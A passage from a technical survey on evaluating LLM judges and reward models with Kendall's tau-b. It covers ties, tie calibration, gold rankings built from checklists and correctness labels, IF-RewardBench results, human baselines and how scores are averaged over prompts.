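Deutsch and colleagues found this in the WMT data, where a segment (a passage of source text) corresponds to a prompt and its translations to the responses. The metric MaTESe imitates MQM annotation, so it produces whole-number scores with many ties. Its average tau-b covered 773 segments, while Metric-X, whose scores are continuous, had a value on 1,133. When Deutsch and colleagues compared the metrics on the 773 segments where both had a value, the ranking of the two reversed.

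A developer could exploit this. Deutsch and colleagues sorted Metric-X's scores into bins of equal width, which turned small differences into ties. Binning only removes information, yet the metric's average tau-b rose, and fewer segments counted toward that average.

The effect can be large. Suppose a judge has a tau-b of 0.8 on each of five easy prompts and 0.2 on each of five hard ones, for an average of 0.5. Its developer then makes it give every response a 7 when it is unsure, which happens on the five hard prompts. If the software drops those prompts, the average rises to 0.8. If it scores them as zero, the average falls to 0.4, which correctly shows that the judge got worse.

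Zero is a reasonable value for a constant list because such a list contains no information about order, and scores unrelated to the gold ranking also average zero. The judge then gains nothing by refusing to answer. On the WMT data, this rule would multiply MaTESe's average by 773/1,133, or 0.68. The annotators saw some difference between the translations in all these segments, which supports the reduction even though it may seem harsh on a metric that gives equal scores to several good translations.

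Comparing judges only on prompts where all of them have a tau-b value, as Deutsch and colleagues did with the 773 segments, is fair to those judges, but it makes each judge's result depend on which others are included. Adding one judge that often ties can remove a third of the prompts for every judge, leaving only prompts where that judge gave different scores to at least some responses.

Coverage, the share of usable prompts on which the judge has a tau-b value, is easy to report and shows how many prompts are missing, but it does not rank the judges. A reader who sees 0.52 at 68% coverage and 0.48 at 100% still has to decide which judge is better. Scoring the missing prompts as zero makes the two averages directly comparable, at 0.35 and 0.48. The safest practice is to use the average with zeros as the main figure and give the coverage next to it.

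Tau-b is undefined for every judge on prompts where the gold ranking ties all responses. Scoring these prompts as zero would only shrink every judge's average by the same factor, so evaluators should exclude them for all judges and report how many they excluded. Tie-aware accuracy is still defined on these prompts because its denominator is the total number of pairs, which is never zero.

### Tie calibration

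Tie-aware accuracy on its own would be unfair to continuous metrics and reward models, which would get nearly every gold tie wrong. Deutsch and colleagues therefore combine it with a procedure called tie calibration, which treats two scores as equal if they differ by no more than a threshold ε. It works as follows:

1. For every pair of responses to the same prompt, calculate the absolute difference between the judge's two scores.
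2. Take zero and each of these differences in turn as a candidate for ε.
3. For each candidate, count every pair with a difference of at most ε as a judge tie, and calculate tie-aware accuracy over the whole dataset.
4. Keep the ε with the highest accuracy, and report that accuracy as the judge's score.

A program can sort the pairs by difference and go from the smallest to the largest, turning one more pair into a tie at each step and updating the counts. This avoids recounting all the pairs for each candidate.

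Suppose responses P, Q, R and S have gold scores of 3, 3, 2 and 1, and a reward model gives them 2.1, 1.9, 1.2 and 1.3.

| ε | Pair that becomes a tie | Pairs right | Tie-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | R and S | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | P and Q | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | Q and S | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | Q and R | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | P and S | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |
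| 0.9 | P and R | 1 of 6 | 0.17 |

The reward model had R and S in the wrong order, so tying them at ε = 0.1 doesn't change the number of correct pairs. At 0.2 it correctly ties P and Q. Each further step replaces a correct order with a tie, and at 0.9 all four responses tie and only P and Q are still correct. Calibration therefore sets ε to 0.2.

The last row also shows that a calibrated judge can never score below a constant one, because a large enough ε makes it constant. As a result, weak judges can all score close to a constant judge. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, give results for 26 metrics on WMT's 2024 English–German data. Two metrics that give every translation of a segment the same score got 0.429. Nine others, including the widely used word-overlap metric BLEU, got between 0.431 and 0.437. The best threshold for these nine probably tied nearly everything,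 so their calibrated accuracies carry almost no information about how well they order translations.

Ties defined by a threshold are not transitive. With ε = 0.6 in the example, P ties with Q and Q ties with S, yet P beats S. No ranking has this pattern, because two items that tie with a third must also tie with each other. Counting pairs still works, but Knight's fast algorithm does not, because it needs tied responses to be adjacent in a sorted list. Sorting scores into fixed bins would restore transitivity, but it would also separate two nearly equal scores that fall on either side of a boundary.

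The procedure's greatest weakness is that it chooses ε on the same data it uses to score the judge. Deutsch and colleagues knew that the best ε differs between datasets, so a threshold tuned on last year's data may fit this year's poorly. They argued that tuning on the test set was still fair because every metric gets the same advantage.

### Later criticism

Perrella and colleagues showed that some metrics get a larger advantage than others. They took two metrics with discrete scores, MaTESe and GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to find errors. They made a copy of each by adding random noise to its scores. The noise was too small to change the order of any two different scores, so it only broke ties, at random. A fair measure should rank the copies no higher than the originals.

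On WMT's Chinese–English data from 2023, Perrella and colleagues removed tied or untied pairs to vary the share of gold ties. When gold ties were few, the noisy copies clearly beat the originals. With no gold ties, the copy of GEMBA-MQM would have ranked second among the metrics compared, and GEMBA-MQM itself second to last. Calibration can remove ties from a continuous metric by setting ε close to zero, but it can't remove a discrete metric's existing ties. When gold ties made up 39% of pairs or less, the best ε for both discrete metrics was exactly zero, because they already produced more ties than necessary.

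A developer who knows that gold ties are rare can raise a judge's tie-aware accuracy by adding noise to its scores, which breaks its ties at random. If the gold ranking also ties a share q of the pairs that the judge ties, leaving the judge's ties alone makes it right on q of these pairs. Breaking them at random makes it right on half of the pairs that the gold ranking does not tie, or (1 − q)/2. Random tie-breaking is therefore more accurate whenever q is below one third.

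Choosing ε on separate data does not solve the problem. Perrella and colleagues set aside 20% of the test set for calibration and varied the share of gold ties in it. The ranking of the metrics changed with that share, and continuous metrics fell in the ranking when the share differed much from that in the remaining 80%. They still prefer separate data because the threshold then cannot be fitted to the exact distribution of ties in the test. They also suggest giving the threshold a fixed meaning by basing it on what a given difference in scores implies about quality.

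For reward models, such a threshold is easy to state as a probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.2 between two scores corresponds to a 55% chance that the higher-scored response wins. A researcher could decide before seeing results to count a pair as a tie whenever that chance is below 55%. This treats all reward models alike only if their probabilities are about equally well calibrated, which the researcher would have to check.

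Dilanni and Deutsch raise a different complaint, although Deutsch had co-written the original proposal. Tie-aware accuracy ignores the size of differences, so a tiny gap in human scores counts as much as a huge one. Their evidence includes a deliberately handicapped metric that is given the translation without the source text, so it can detect clumsy language but not whether the meaning is right. Tie-aware accuracy ranked this metric 6th of 26 on the 2024 English–German data. On the 2023 data, tie-aware accuracy ranked two further rounds of human annotation 5th and 8th, below several automatic metrics.

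To find the cause, Dilanni and Deutsch built an artificial metric for each category of translation error. Each metric detected the errors in its own category perfectly and detected nothing else. The metrics' tie-aware accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of errors in the category (Spearman correlation of 0.66) than with how heavily annotators weighted each error (0.30). A metric can therefore score well by detecting many errors that carry little weight.

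Their alternative, Pairwise Difference Pearson, resembles tau-b more than its name suggests. It takes every pair of translations of the same segment, writes x for the difference in human scores and y for the difference in the metric's scores, and calculates

Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

over the pairs from all segments together. This is the formula for tau-b with actual differences in place of the signs +1, 0 and −1. Ties need no special rule, because a gold tie simply has x = 0 and a near-tie has a small x that contributes little. One segment with constant scores causes no trouble either, and if a metric's scores are constant on every segment, the result is set to zero. The new measure ranked the handicapped metric 16th and the two rounds of human annotation 1st and 2nd.

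The same complaint applies to tau-b, which uses only the signs of score differences and ignores their size. But the evidence for Pairwise Difference Pearson as an alternative rests on the assumption that people annotate better than any metric, and on results from only four language pairs. Pairwise Difference Pearson is also sensitive to a single extreme score, and it requires scores whose differences are meaningful. Places in a ranked list don't meet that requirement, and an LLM judge's grades from 1 to 10 may not either.

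### Current practice

WMT used tau-b for individual segments in 2021 and 2022 and replaced it with calibrated tie-aware accuracy in 2023. Lavie and colleagues report that this accuracy, calculated among translations of the same source text, was still WMT's main segment-level measure in 2025. That year, LLM judges were best at ranking whole translation systems, but three simple metrics that compare a translation with a reference, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, took the top places on individual segments. In the 2024 English–German results, all three had been among the nine metrics that barely beat a constant score. Lavie and colleagues call the 2025 outcome surprising and say it needs more analysis. The texts, languages and annotation method had also changed, so the measure may not be the cause.

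WMT (2026) moved to human scores between 0 and 100, which annotators set while looking at three translations side by side. In the task description, WMT promised a ranking by correlation with these scores but did not name the coefficient for individual segments. The WMT (2026) overview also lists a new task in which systems decide whether a translation is free of errors. Most gold ties in the 2022 data were pairs of error-free translations, so this task directly tests much of what tie-aware accuracy was designed to capture.

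The 2026 *Speech Translation Metrics track* at IWSLT, an annual conference on spoken-language translation, still uses tau-b to score metrics on individual segments. The organisers describe it as a measure of how well a metric selects the best translation of a given source, although tau-b gives the best translation no more weight than the worst.

### When gold ties should count

The case for tau-b is strongest when gold ties may hide real differences. For example, two programs that each pass seven of ten hidden tests may fail different ones, and one may be much closer to working. A judge that prefers that program could be right, yet tie-aware accuracy would count this preference as an error as serious as preferring a broken program to a perfect one. In tau-b, the preference only adds one to J. If gold ties are entirely uninformative, Somers' D over gold-decided pairs is better still, because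 it ignores those ties.

Tau-b also suits uses in which the judge has to choose even between equally good responses. If a developer will keep one of eight responses and two are equally good, it does not matter which of the two the judge prefers. Tau-b has no threshold to tune, so two research groups with the same scores will get the same number if they handle prompts where tau-b is undefined in the same way.

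Ties are harder to handle in training, because standardising scores within each group, as Liu and colleagues did, magnifies small differences. Three equally good responses with scores of 7.01, 7.00 and 6.99 get training signals of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same as if the scores had been 9, 5 and 1. Spurious differences between scores therefore affect the model as much as real ones would. Tau-b cannot detect this problem, because it is undefined on a prompt whose responses are all equally good. A researcher who plans to train with a judge should therefore measure separately, on those prompts, how often the judge ties the responses or how far apart it scores them.

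## Building the gold ranking

How a gold tie should count depends on what it means, and that depends on where the gold ranking came from.

### Sources of gold order

Most gold rankings come from one of four sources. Some of these produce a partial order, which leaves some pairs of responses unordered.

| Source | Usual result | Why two responses may have no order |
|---|---|---|
| Graded ratings | An order with ties | Their average ratings are equal |
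| Pairwise votes | An order with ties, or a partial order | Annotators declared a draw or contradicted one another |
| Checklists of requirements | A partial order | Each response meets a requirement that the other fails |
| Automatic correctness checks | Two groups, right and wrong | Both are right or both are wrong |

Graded ratings are easy to collect because people can score one response at a time. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, several people rate each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, 2025). Averaging three people's ratings gives 13 possible values instead of five, which removes many ties. But combining the five attributes into one ranking requires weights, and different weights can reverse the order of two responses. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues,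 2024) adds that people who use such scales are not trying to rank the items. Equal ratings therefore don't show that anyone compared two responses and found them equally good.

Pairwise votes compare responses directly, but they can conflict. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark for Chinese reward models by having people compare five responses to each prompt, three at a time, in five separate tasks. Different annotators did the tasks, so their preferences sometimes formed cycles. An algorithm gave the responses in each cycle the same rank and repeated this until no cycles remained. The finished benchmark has 2,492 prompts and 17,600 ordered pairs, about 71% of the pairs that five responses per prompt can form. Some of the remaining pairs are ties that annotators declared, and others are ties that the algorithm created from contradictory preferences.

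Automatic checks are cheap and consistent when a task has a verifiable answer. PPE Correctness, part of Frick and colleagues' benchmark, has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each. Its labels come from tasks such as maths problems and programming exercises, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026). Such labels don't show which of two correct responses is better. Chen and colleagues use some datasets with preferences as the gold standard and others with correctness labels, so gold ties can have different meanings even within a single study.

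### Incomparable is not tied

Checklists produce pairs that nobody can order without further assumptions. Suppose a prompt has three requirements and annotators record which ones each response meets:

| Response | Requirement 1 | Requirement 2 | Requirement 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | met | met | met |
| X | met | met | failed |
| Y | failed | met | met |
| Z | failed | met | failed |

One response Pareto-dominates another if it meets every requirement that the other meets and at least one more. W dominates the other three, and X and Y both dominate Z, which orders five of the six pairs. X and Y are incomparable. Of the two, only X meets the first requirement and only Y meets the third, so which is better depends on which requirement matters more.

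Suppose a judge ranks the responses W, X, Y and Z without ties and orders all five decided pairs correctly, so C = 5 and D = 0. If the evaluator leaves out the pair X and Y, then G = J = 5 and tau-b is 5/√(5 × 5) = 1.00. If the evaluator counts the pair as a gold tie, J rises to 6 and tau-b falls to 5/√(5 × 6) ≈ 0.91. The judge loses 0.09 for ranking X and Y when the gold ranking does not. A judge that gave X and Y equal scores and ordered the other five pairs correctly would get 1.00 either way.

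Treating incomparable pairs as ties can also contradict the rest of the gold order. If the example also includes a response V that meets only the third requirement, X is incomparable with both Y and V, but Y dominates V. Tying X with both would force Y and V to tie, so no list of gold scores can represent this pattern. Standard functions such as SciPy's take two lists of scores, so the evaluator has to count the decided pairs directly instead.

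One way to avoid the problem is to score each response by the share of requirements it meets. In the example, X and Y would both get 2/3 and be tied. With other checklists, this method orders incomparable pairs. A response that meets two minor requirements would rank above one that meets only the most important requirement. That may be reasonable if the requirements are equally important, but the evaluator would be adding that assumption to the annotations.

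Another option is to report the lowest and highest possible tau, which Tsatsanis (2025) proposes in *Quantifying Uncertainty due to Ties in Rank Correlation Coefficients* for ties that reflect uncertainty instead of equality. If X is better than Y, the judge in the example orders all six pairs correctly and its tau is 1.00. If Y is better, the judge orders five pairs correctly and one incorrectly, and its tau is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. One undecided pair out of six already makes the range about 0.33 wide, so this method is most useful when few pairs are uncertain.

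### Right-or-wrong labels

If a judge never ties, its tau-b can be no higher than the square root of the share of pairs that the gold ranking decides. This ceiling is often low when the gold ranking comes from correctness labels, because they tie so many pairs. How close a judge comes to the ceiling depends on its AUC.

AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct responses that score above a threshold against the share of incorrect ones that do, as the threshold varies. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting ties as half. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. On a single prompt, AUC equals half-credit accuracy. *ARCHER* (2026), a paper on reasoning in small language models, uses AUC to test how well several kinds of reward score separate correct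 from incorrect solutions.

Suppose a of the n responses to a prompt are correct and b are incorrect, and the judge gives all of them different scores. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The gold labels decide only pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, so G = ab. The judge decides every pair, so J = n(n − 1)/2.
2. The judge orders a share AUC of the gold-decided pairs correctly and the rest wrongly, so C − D = ab × AUC − ab × (1 − AUC) = ab(2·AUC − 1).
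3. Dividing by √(G × J) gives tau-b = (2·AUC − 1) × √(ab / (n(n − 1)/2)).

The square root is that ceiling, which the judge reaches when its AUC is 1.

| Responses | Correct | Gold-decided pairs | All pairs | Tau-b of a perfect untied judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 28 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 28 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 1 | 31 | 496 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 16 | 256 | 496 | 0.72 |

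*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that 1,763 of the 1,865 items in RewardBench 2 have one correct response out of four. A reward model that ranked the correct response first for all of these items would have a mean tau-b of only 0.71 on them. With 32 responses, the highest possible tau-b depends heavily on how hard the prompt is. A perfect judge gets 0.72 when half the responses are correct and 0.25 when only one is.

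A judge that gives tied scores can exceed the ceiling even if it is worse at finding the correct response. Suppose one response out of 32 is correct, and an LLM judge marks each response right or wrong. It marks three as right, including the correct one. Then C = 29, D = 0 and Tj = 2, so G = 31 and J = 3 × 29 = 87. Tau-b is 29/√(31 × 87) ≈ 0.56, whereas a perfect reward model gets 0.25 on the same prompt. The reward model would always select the correct response, but the LLM judge would select it only one time in three if it chose at random among the responses it marked right.

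For right-or-wrong labels, AUC is a better measure of ordering than tau-b because a judge that never gives tied scores can still reach the maximum of 1. The value 2·AUC − 1 equals Somers' D over pairs with different gold labels, whether or not the judge gives tied scores. An evaluator who still uses tau-b should publish the score that a perfect judge with no ties would get on the same prompts.

### IF-RewardBench

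IF-RewardBench, which Wen and colleagues released in March 2026, is the largest published test that scores judges by tau-b using a partial order. It measures how well judges rank responses by how fully the responses follow instructions. Of its 842 instructions, 393 are single requests, 202 come at the end of a longer conversation, and 247 include a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from an application's developer.

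For each instruction, one of sixteen language models wrote all eight responses, which reduced differences in style unrelated to following instructions. Scripts checked some of the requirements. For the rest, two annotators independently judged whether each response met each requirement, and a third person checked their disagreements and a sample of their other answers. The two annotators initially agreed on 92% of these judgments, but much of that agreement would have occurred by chance because most requirements were met. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67.

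Wen and colleagues then recorded a preference wherever one response Pareto-dominated another. Two more annotators reviewed each preference and rejected unclear cases, such as those in which both responses broke a requirement but the supposedly worse one broke it less badly. About 71% of the preferences passed this review. Wen and colleagues finally removed responses that no longer belonged to any ordered pair, which left an average of 7.14 responses and 10.86 preferences per instruction.

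The test covered 22 judges. The table gives the human result and a selection of the judges' mean tau-b values, with and without a checklist of the requirements. The reward models could not use the checklist.

| Judge | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.755 | not tested |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | not tested |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.525 | not tested |
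| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.181 | 0.048 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (best reward model) | not applicable | 0.133 |
| M-Prometheus-14B (worst reward model) | not applicable | 0.020 |

Without a checklist, some language models scored even lower than the best reward model. With a checklist, language models were much better at recognising met requirements than failed ones. Gemini-3-Pro's F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of reported cases that are real, was 0.91 for met requirements and 0.68 for failed ones. Humans had a smaller gap, scoring 0.92 and 0.74. Ranking was harder when stronger models had written the responses, probably because those responses differed less in quality.

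Newer judges have improved on some of these results. *Skill-RM* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B without the benchmark's checklists. The model scored 0.411 by itself and 0.524 when it could consult written judging guidelines and run short programs to check the responses. The higher score is slightly above Gemini-3-Flash's 0.513. Because the guidelines include splitting an instruction into separate requirements, part of the gain may come from the judge making its own checklist. Models stronger than Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.1 have since appeared, so the human lead in the table may no longer hold.

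#### Undecided pairs

The published scores are hard to interpret because about half of the pairs have no gold order. An average of 7.14 responses makes about 22 pairs, but only 10.86 on average have a recorded preference. The rest are pairs whose responses met the same requirements, pairs whose responses were incomparable, and pairs that the annotators rejected as unclear.

Wen and colleagues do not say whether undecided pairs count as gold ties or drop out of the calculation. The choice makes a large difference for judges that rarely tie. If undecided pairs drop out, Gemini-3-Flash's score of 0.513 without a checklist means it ordered about 76% of the decided pairs correctly. If they count as gold ties, a judge that never ties could not average much more than √(10.86/22) ≈ 0.70, and the same score would mean about 87%. The human score of 0.755 is above this limit, but it doesn't show which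 method was used, because checklist grades often tie and the limit doesn't apply to them.

The description of Wen and colleagues' published code names the two scripts that calculate the results but does not give the rule for undecided pairs. Anyone comparing a new judge with the published figures should therefore run those scripts instead of writing new ones.

#### Scores below zero

Fifty of the instructions come from IHEval, an earlier benchmark in which the system prompt and the user's request often conflict. In one example, the system prompt requires a single sentence in double quotation marks, and the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The gold ranking assumes that the system prompt takes priority, but GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6 both preferred the response that obeyed the user.

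Fourteen of the 16 judges tested on these instructions without a checklist had a negative tau-b. GLM-4.6 had the lowest, at −0.568, and only GPT-5-mini (0.211) and Gemini-3-Flash (0.161) were above zero. Most judges were therefore consistently applying a different rule from the one behind the gold ranking, rather than ranking at random.

These 50 instructions also account for most of the apparent difficulty of system prompts. GLM-4.6 scored 0.189 on all 247 instructions with a system prompt, compared with 0.359 on single requests. If each instruction counts equally, its average on the other 197 would be about 0.38. The same calculation gives about 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 0.208 on the whole group. Most of the loss comes from one rule about priority, and a clearer judging prompt might fix the problem, so a developer who reads only the group average could wrongly conclude that these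 judges handle system prompts badly in general.

### Human baselines

A human baseline measures how closely people can reproduce the gold ranking, but it depends on how many people contributed to each answer. The baseline of 0.755 on IF-RewardBench comes from a small team of annotators and inspectors, and one person working alone would probably score lower.

Researchers often compare a judge's agreement with the majority of annotators to the annotators' agreement with one another. This favours the judge because a majority is less noisy than one person, so even a judge no better than a typical annotator should agree with the majority more often than two annotators agree with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and an LLM judge decided which of two arguments was more persuasive. Two people agreed 56% of the time, and the judge agreed with the human majority 72% of the time.

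A fairer test is to remove one person at a time and compare how well that person and the judge agree with the rest. In the same experiment, the judge did at least as well as the removed person in 84% of comparisons. This is better evidence that the judge matched a typical annotator, although that is not a demanding standard on a question where people disagreed this much.

### Noise in the gold ranking

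Errors in the gold ranking lower the score of even a perfect judge. Suppose no responses are truly tied and the annotators reverse each gold pair independently with probability e. A perfect judge then agrees with the gold ranking on a share 1 − e of the pairs and disagrees on a share e, so its expected tau-b is

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e.

Suppose annotators reverse a fraction e of the pairs, and a judge's errors are unrelated to theirs. If the judge's tau-b with the true order is t, its expected tau-b with the annotators' order is t(1 − 2e). When annotators reverse one pair in ten, the best possible judge therefore has an expected score of 0.8. Noise of this kind shrinks all expected scores by the same proportion, so on average it leaves the ranking of the judges unchanged.

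Two annotators who each make errors at this rate have an expected tau-b of only (1 − 2e)² with each other, because both contribute noise. With e = 0.1, that is 0.64, while the perfect judge gets 0.8 with either annotator. If two annotators agree on a share A of the pairs, 2A − 1 estimates (1 − 2e)², so √(2A − 1) estimates the ceiling for a comparison with one annotator. For the persuasive arguments, A = 0.56 gives a ceiling of about 0.35, or 67% agreement.

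In practice, annotators' and judges' errors are not independent. Annotators make most of their mistakes on close pairs, which judges also find difficult. Annotators and judges also share some errors. If both prefer longer responses regardless of quality, the judge's measured tau-b will be higher than the formula predicts, and part of it will come from this shared bias.

Narayanan shows how misleading a noise ceiling can be on its own. For ratings averaged over a panel of k people, the highest Pearson correlation that a judge can expect is √R, where R is the reliability of the panel's average. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates this from the reliability r of one rater:

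R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

On the coherence of the news summaries, a single expert had a reliability of 0.559, so three experts together have a reliability of 0.79 and a ceiling of 0.89. The five crowdworkers had an even higher ceiling, 0.91, yet the judge's scores were almost unrelated to their ratings. Raters can agree with one another while rating the wrong thing, and we can't detect this from their reliability. The experts' reliability may also be too high, since they saw one another's first scores before giving their final ones.

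### Contested pairs

An overall correlation can hide errors that become obvious on cases where people agree. Elangovan and colleagues tested this with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge on MNLI, a dataset in which five people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

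| Items | People with one another | Judge with human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge seems to match human performance on the whole dataset but falls well short on the unanimous items. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels create the illusion of human-level judging. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge, because selecting only unanimous items guarantees a human figure of 1.00. The judge's own errors are stronger evidence. It disagreed with the human answer on 11% of the items where all five people agreed, and label noise is unlikely to explain most of those disagreements.

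When several people have compared each pair, an evaluator can apply the same check to tau-b by calculating it separately for pairs on which the annotators were nearly unanimous and pairs on which they split. A judge's own uncertainty is a poor substitute for these extra annotations. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared the spread of a judge's possible ratings with the spread of human ratings on 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2. The two were only weakly related for three attributes and unrelated for the other two.

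Some disagreement among annotators isn't error. Narayanan points to work by Luke Guerdan and colleagues (2025) on how judge validation is affected by whether annotators must choose one answer or may mark every answer they consider reasonable. If people have to choose between X and Y in the checklist example, their votes may split evenly, which looks like noise. Allowing them to accept both would show that either order is defensible.

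Leaving out contested pairs, as Wen and colleagues did, makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also makes the test easier because the clearest pairs are the most likely to be kept. Tau-b computed on the remaining pairs will therefore tend to overstate how well a judge orders everything it ranks in use. Evaluators who remove contested pairs should report how many they removed and, if those pairs have a provisional order, the judge's tau-b with them included.

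## Averaging over prompts and estimating error

A benchmark usually has hundreds of prompts, and researchers combine the data from them into a single tau-b in three ways. The resulting values can differ widely, even in sign, because they measure different abilities.

### Three levels

Suppose n language models each answer the same M prompts, and each of the M × n responses has a gold score and a judge score.

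Within-prompt tau-b compares a response only with other responses to the same prompt. The researcher calculates tau-b for each prompt and takes the average:

within-prompt tau-b = (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_M) / M.

Here τ₁ is the tau-b on the first prompt, and so on. If the judge ties every response to a prompt, that prompt's tau-b is set to zero. Agreement within each prompt matters for best-of-n selection and for training on groups of responses, since both compare responses to the same prompt.

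Pooled tau-b calculates a single coefficient over all M × n responses, so it also compares answers to different prompts. This suits decisions that require such comparisons. For example, a company may want to send the worst 5% of a chatbot's answers to human reviewers, whatever the questions were.

System-level tau-b compares the n models' mean gold scores with their mean judge scores, both averaged over the M prompts. It is the right level for choosing between models or checking a leaderboard. Averages over many prompts are rarely equal, so there are few ties and the variants of tau mostly agree.

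*Ties Matter* describes another grouping, which correlates the scores of each model's responses across prompts and then averages over models. It measures how well a judge identifies the prompts that a given model handles badly. For individual segments, WMT traditionally used the within-prompt average, switched to pooling in 2021, and reported all three segment-level groupings in 2022, so readers can't compare its published values across those years without checking which grouping each one uses.

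### When pooling misleads

A judge can get every within-prompt comparison wrong and still have a positive pooled tau-b:

| | Gold scores | Judge's scores | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.9, 0.8 | 9, 9.5 | −1 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.3, 0.2 | 3, 3.5 | −1 |
| Both prompts pooled | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 | 9, 9.5, 3, 3.5 | +0.33 |

The four pooled responses make six pairs. The two pairs within a prompt are discordant, but the four pairs that cross prompts are concordant, because both responses to prompt 1 have higher gold and judge scores than both responses to prompt 2. Tau-b is therefore (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Best-of-2 selection with this judge would pick the worse response for both prompts. If one model wrote the first response to each prompt and another model wrote the second, the models' average gold scores are 0.6 and 0.5 and their average judge scores are 6 and 6.5, so system-level tau-b is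 −1, the same as within each prompt.

The opposite can also happen. If the judge had given 3.5 and 3 on prompt 1 and 9.5 and 9 on prompt 2, it would have ordered the responses to each prompt correctly. Its within-prompt average would be +1, but its pooled tau-b would be −0.33.

In a benchmark of realistic size, pairs of responses to different prompts far outnumber pairs of responses to the same prompt. With eight responses to each of 500 prompts, the 4,000 responses form about eight million pairs, of which only 14,000, fewer than one in 500, are pairs of responses to the same prompt. Pooled tau-b then mostly measures whether the judge gives higher scores on prompts that tend to get good answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in a judge's scores and 81% of the variance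 in the reference scores.

One of the two constant metrics that Dilanni and Deutsch tested, a "sentinel", can benefit from this. It was trained on past human ratings to score a translation by its source text alone, so it can't tell which translation of a segment is best. But it can learn that some texts are hard to translate, and pooling would reward it for that. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) cites the work on sentinels as evidence that pooled grouping can be unfair.

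Bradley–Terry training leaves the offset between a reward model's scores on different prompts arbitrary, so a low pooled tau-b may reflect offsets that would not affect which response is selected for a prompt. If a judge's scores come from win counts within each prompt, every prompt has the same average score, so a pooled tau-b makes little sense.

### Ranking whole models

A judge that is weak at comparing individual responses can still rank models accurately when its results are averaged over many prompts. Suppose model A gives a better answer than model B on each of 500 prompts, and a judge picks the better answer 60% of the time, with independent errors. Its within-prompt tau-b averages 0.2. But it will prefer model A's answer on about 300 of the 500 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 11, so it will almost certainly rank A first.

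Averaging over prompts improves a judge's ranking of models only if its errors cancel. For example, suppose ten models have the same true order on every prompt, and two judges each reverse nine of the 45 pairs on each prompt, for a within-prompt tau-b of 0.6. The first judge's errors fall on different pairs from prompt to prompt, so its averages will probably put the models in the right order. The second judge always ranks the worst model first, so it reverses the same nine pairs every time, and its system-level tau-b stays at 0.6 no matter how many prompts are included.

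*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) was an early benchmark of judges at this level. In it, 48 judges each scored the responses of 63 language models to 500 difficult prompts. Eight of the judges were reward models, and the other forty were ten language models, each prompted in four ways. The gold ranking came from about 300,000 human votes on Chatbot Arena, which covered 59 of the 63 models.

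The best judge was Qwen2.5-72B choosing from five verbal grades between "Very Bad" and "Very Good". It reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, which means it ordered about 91% of the pairs of models correctly. A reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.82, the same as GPT-4o. How the judge was asked to score responses mattered almost as much as the choice of language model. The average tau was 0.75 when the judge gave grades from 0 to 100, 0.74 when it gave verbal grades, 0.71 when it compared each response with a fixed opponent's, and 0.68 when the score was the probability that it would answer "yes" to whether the response was good.

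Gera and colleagues also found errors that averaging doesn't cancel. Most judges overrated the model Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 ranked 27th in the human votes, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Judges whose errors favoured or penalised particular models more strongly tended to have a lower tau (a correlation of −0.56). This helps explain why the judges that did best on RewardBench's pairs were not always the best at ranking models.

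Arena visitors voted on responses to their own prompts, while the judges scored responses to a separate set chosen to resemble them, so the difference in prompts may explain some of the disagreement. The judges also date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

The method of averaging can matter too. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.1-70B to grade responses from 18 models one at a time. Ranking the models by mean grade gave a tau of 0.40 with Chatbot Arena. Converting the same grades into wins and losses within each prompt raised tau to 0.73, because most of the grades were nearly identical and counting wins preserved small differences that the mean obscured. With GPT-4o on another set of prompts, however, the mean gave the higher tau, 0.87 against 0.80, and Gera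 and colleagues found no significant difference between methods overall. Trying both methods on models whose order is known is therefore worthwhile.

### Models that are close together

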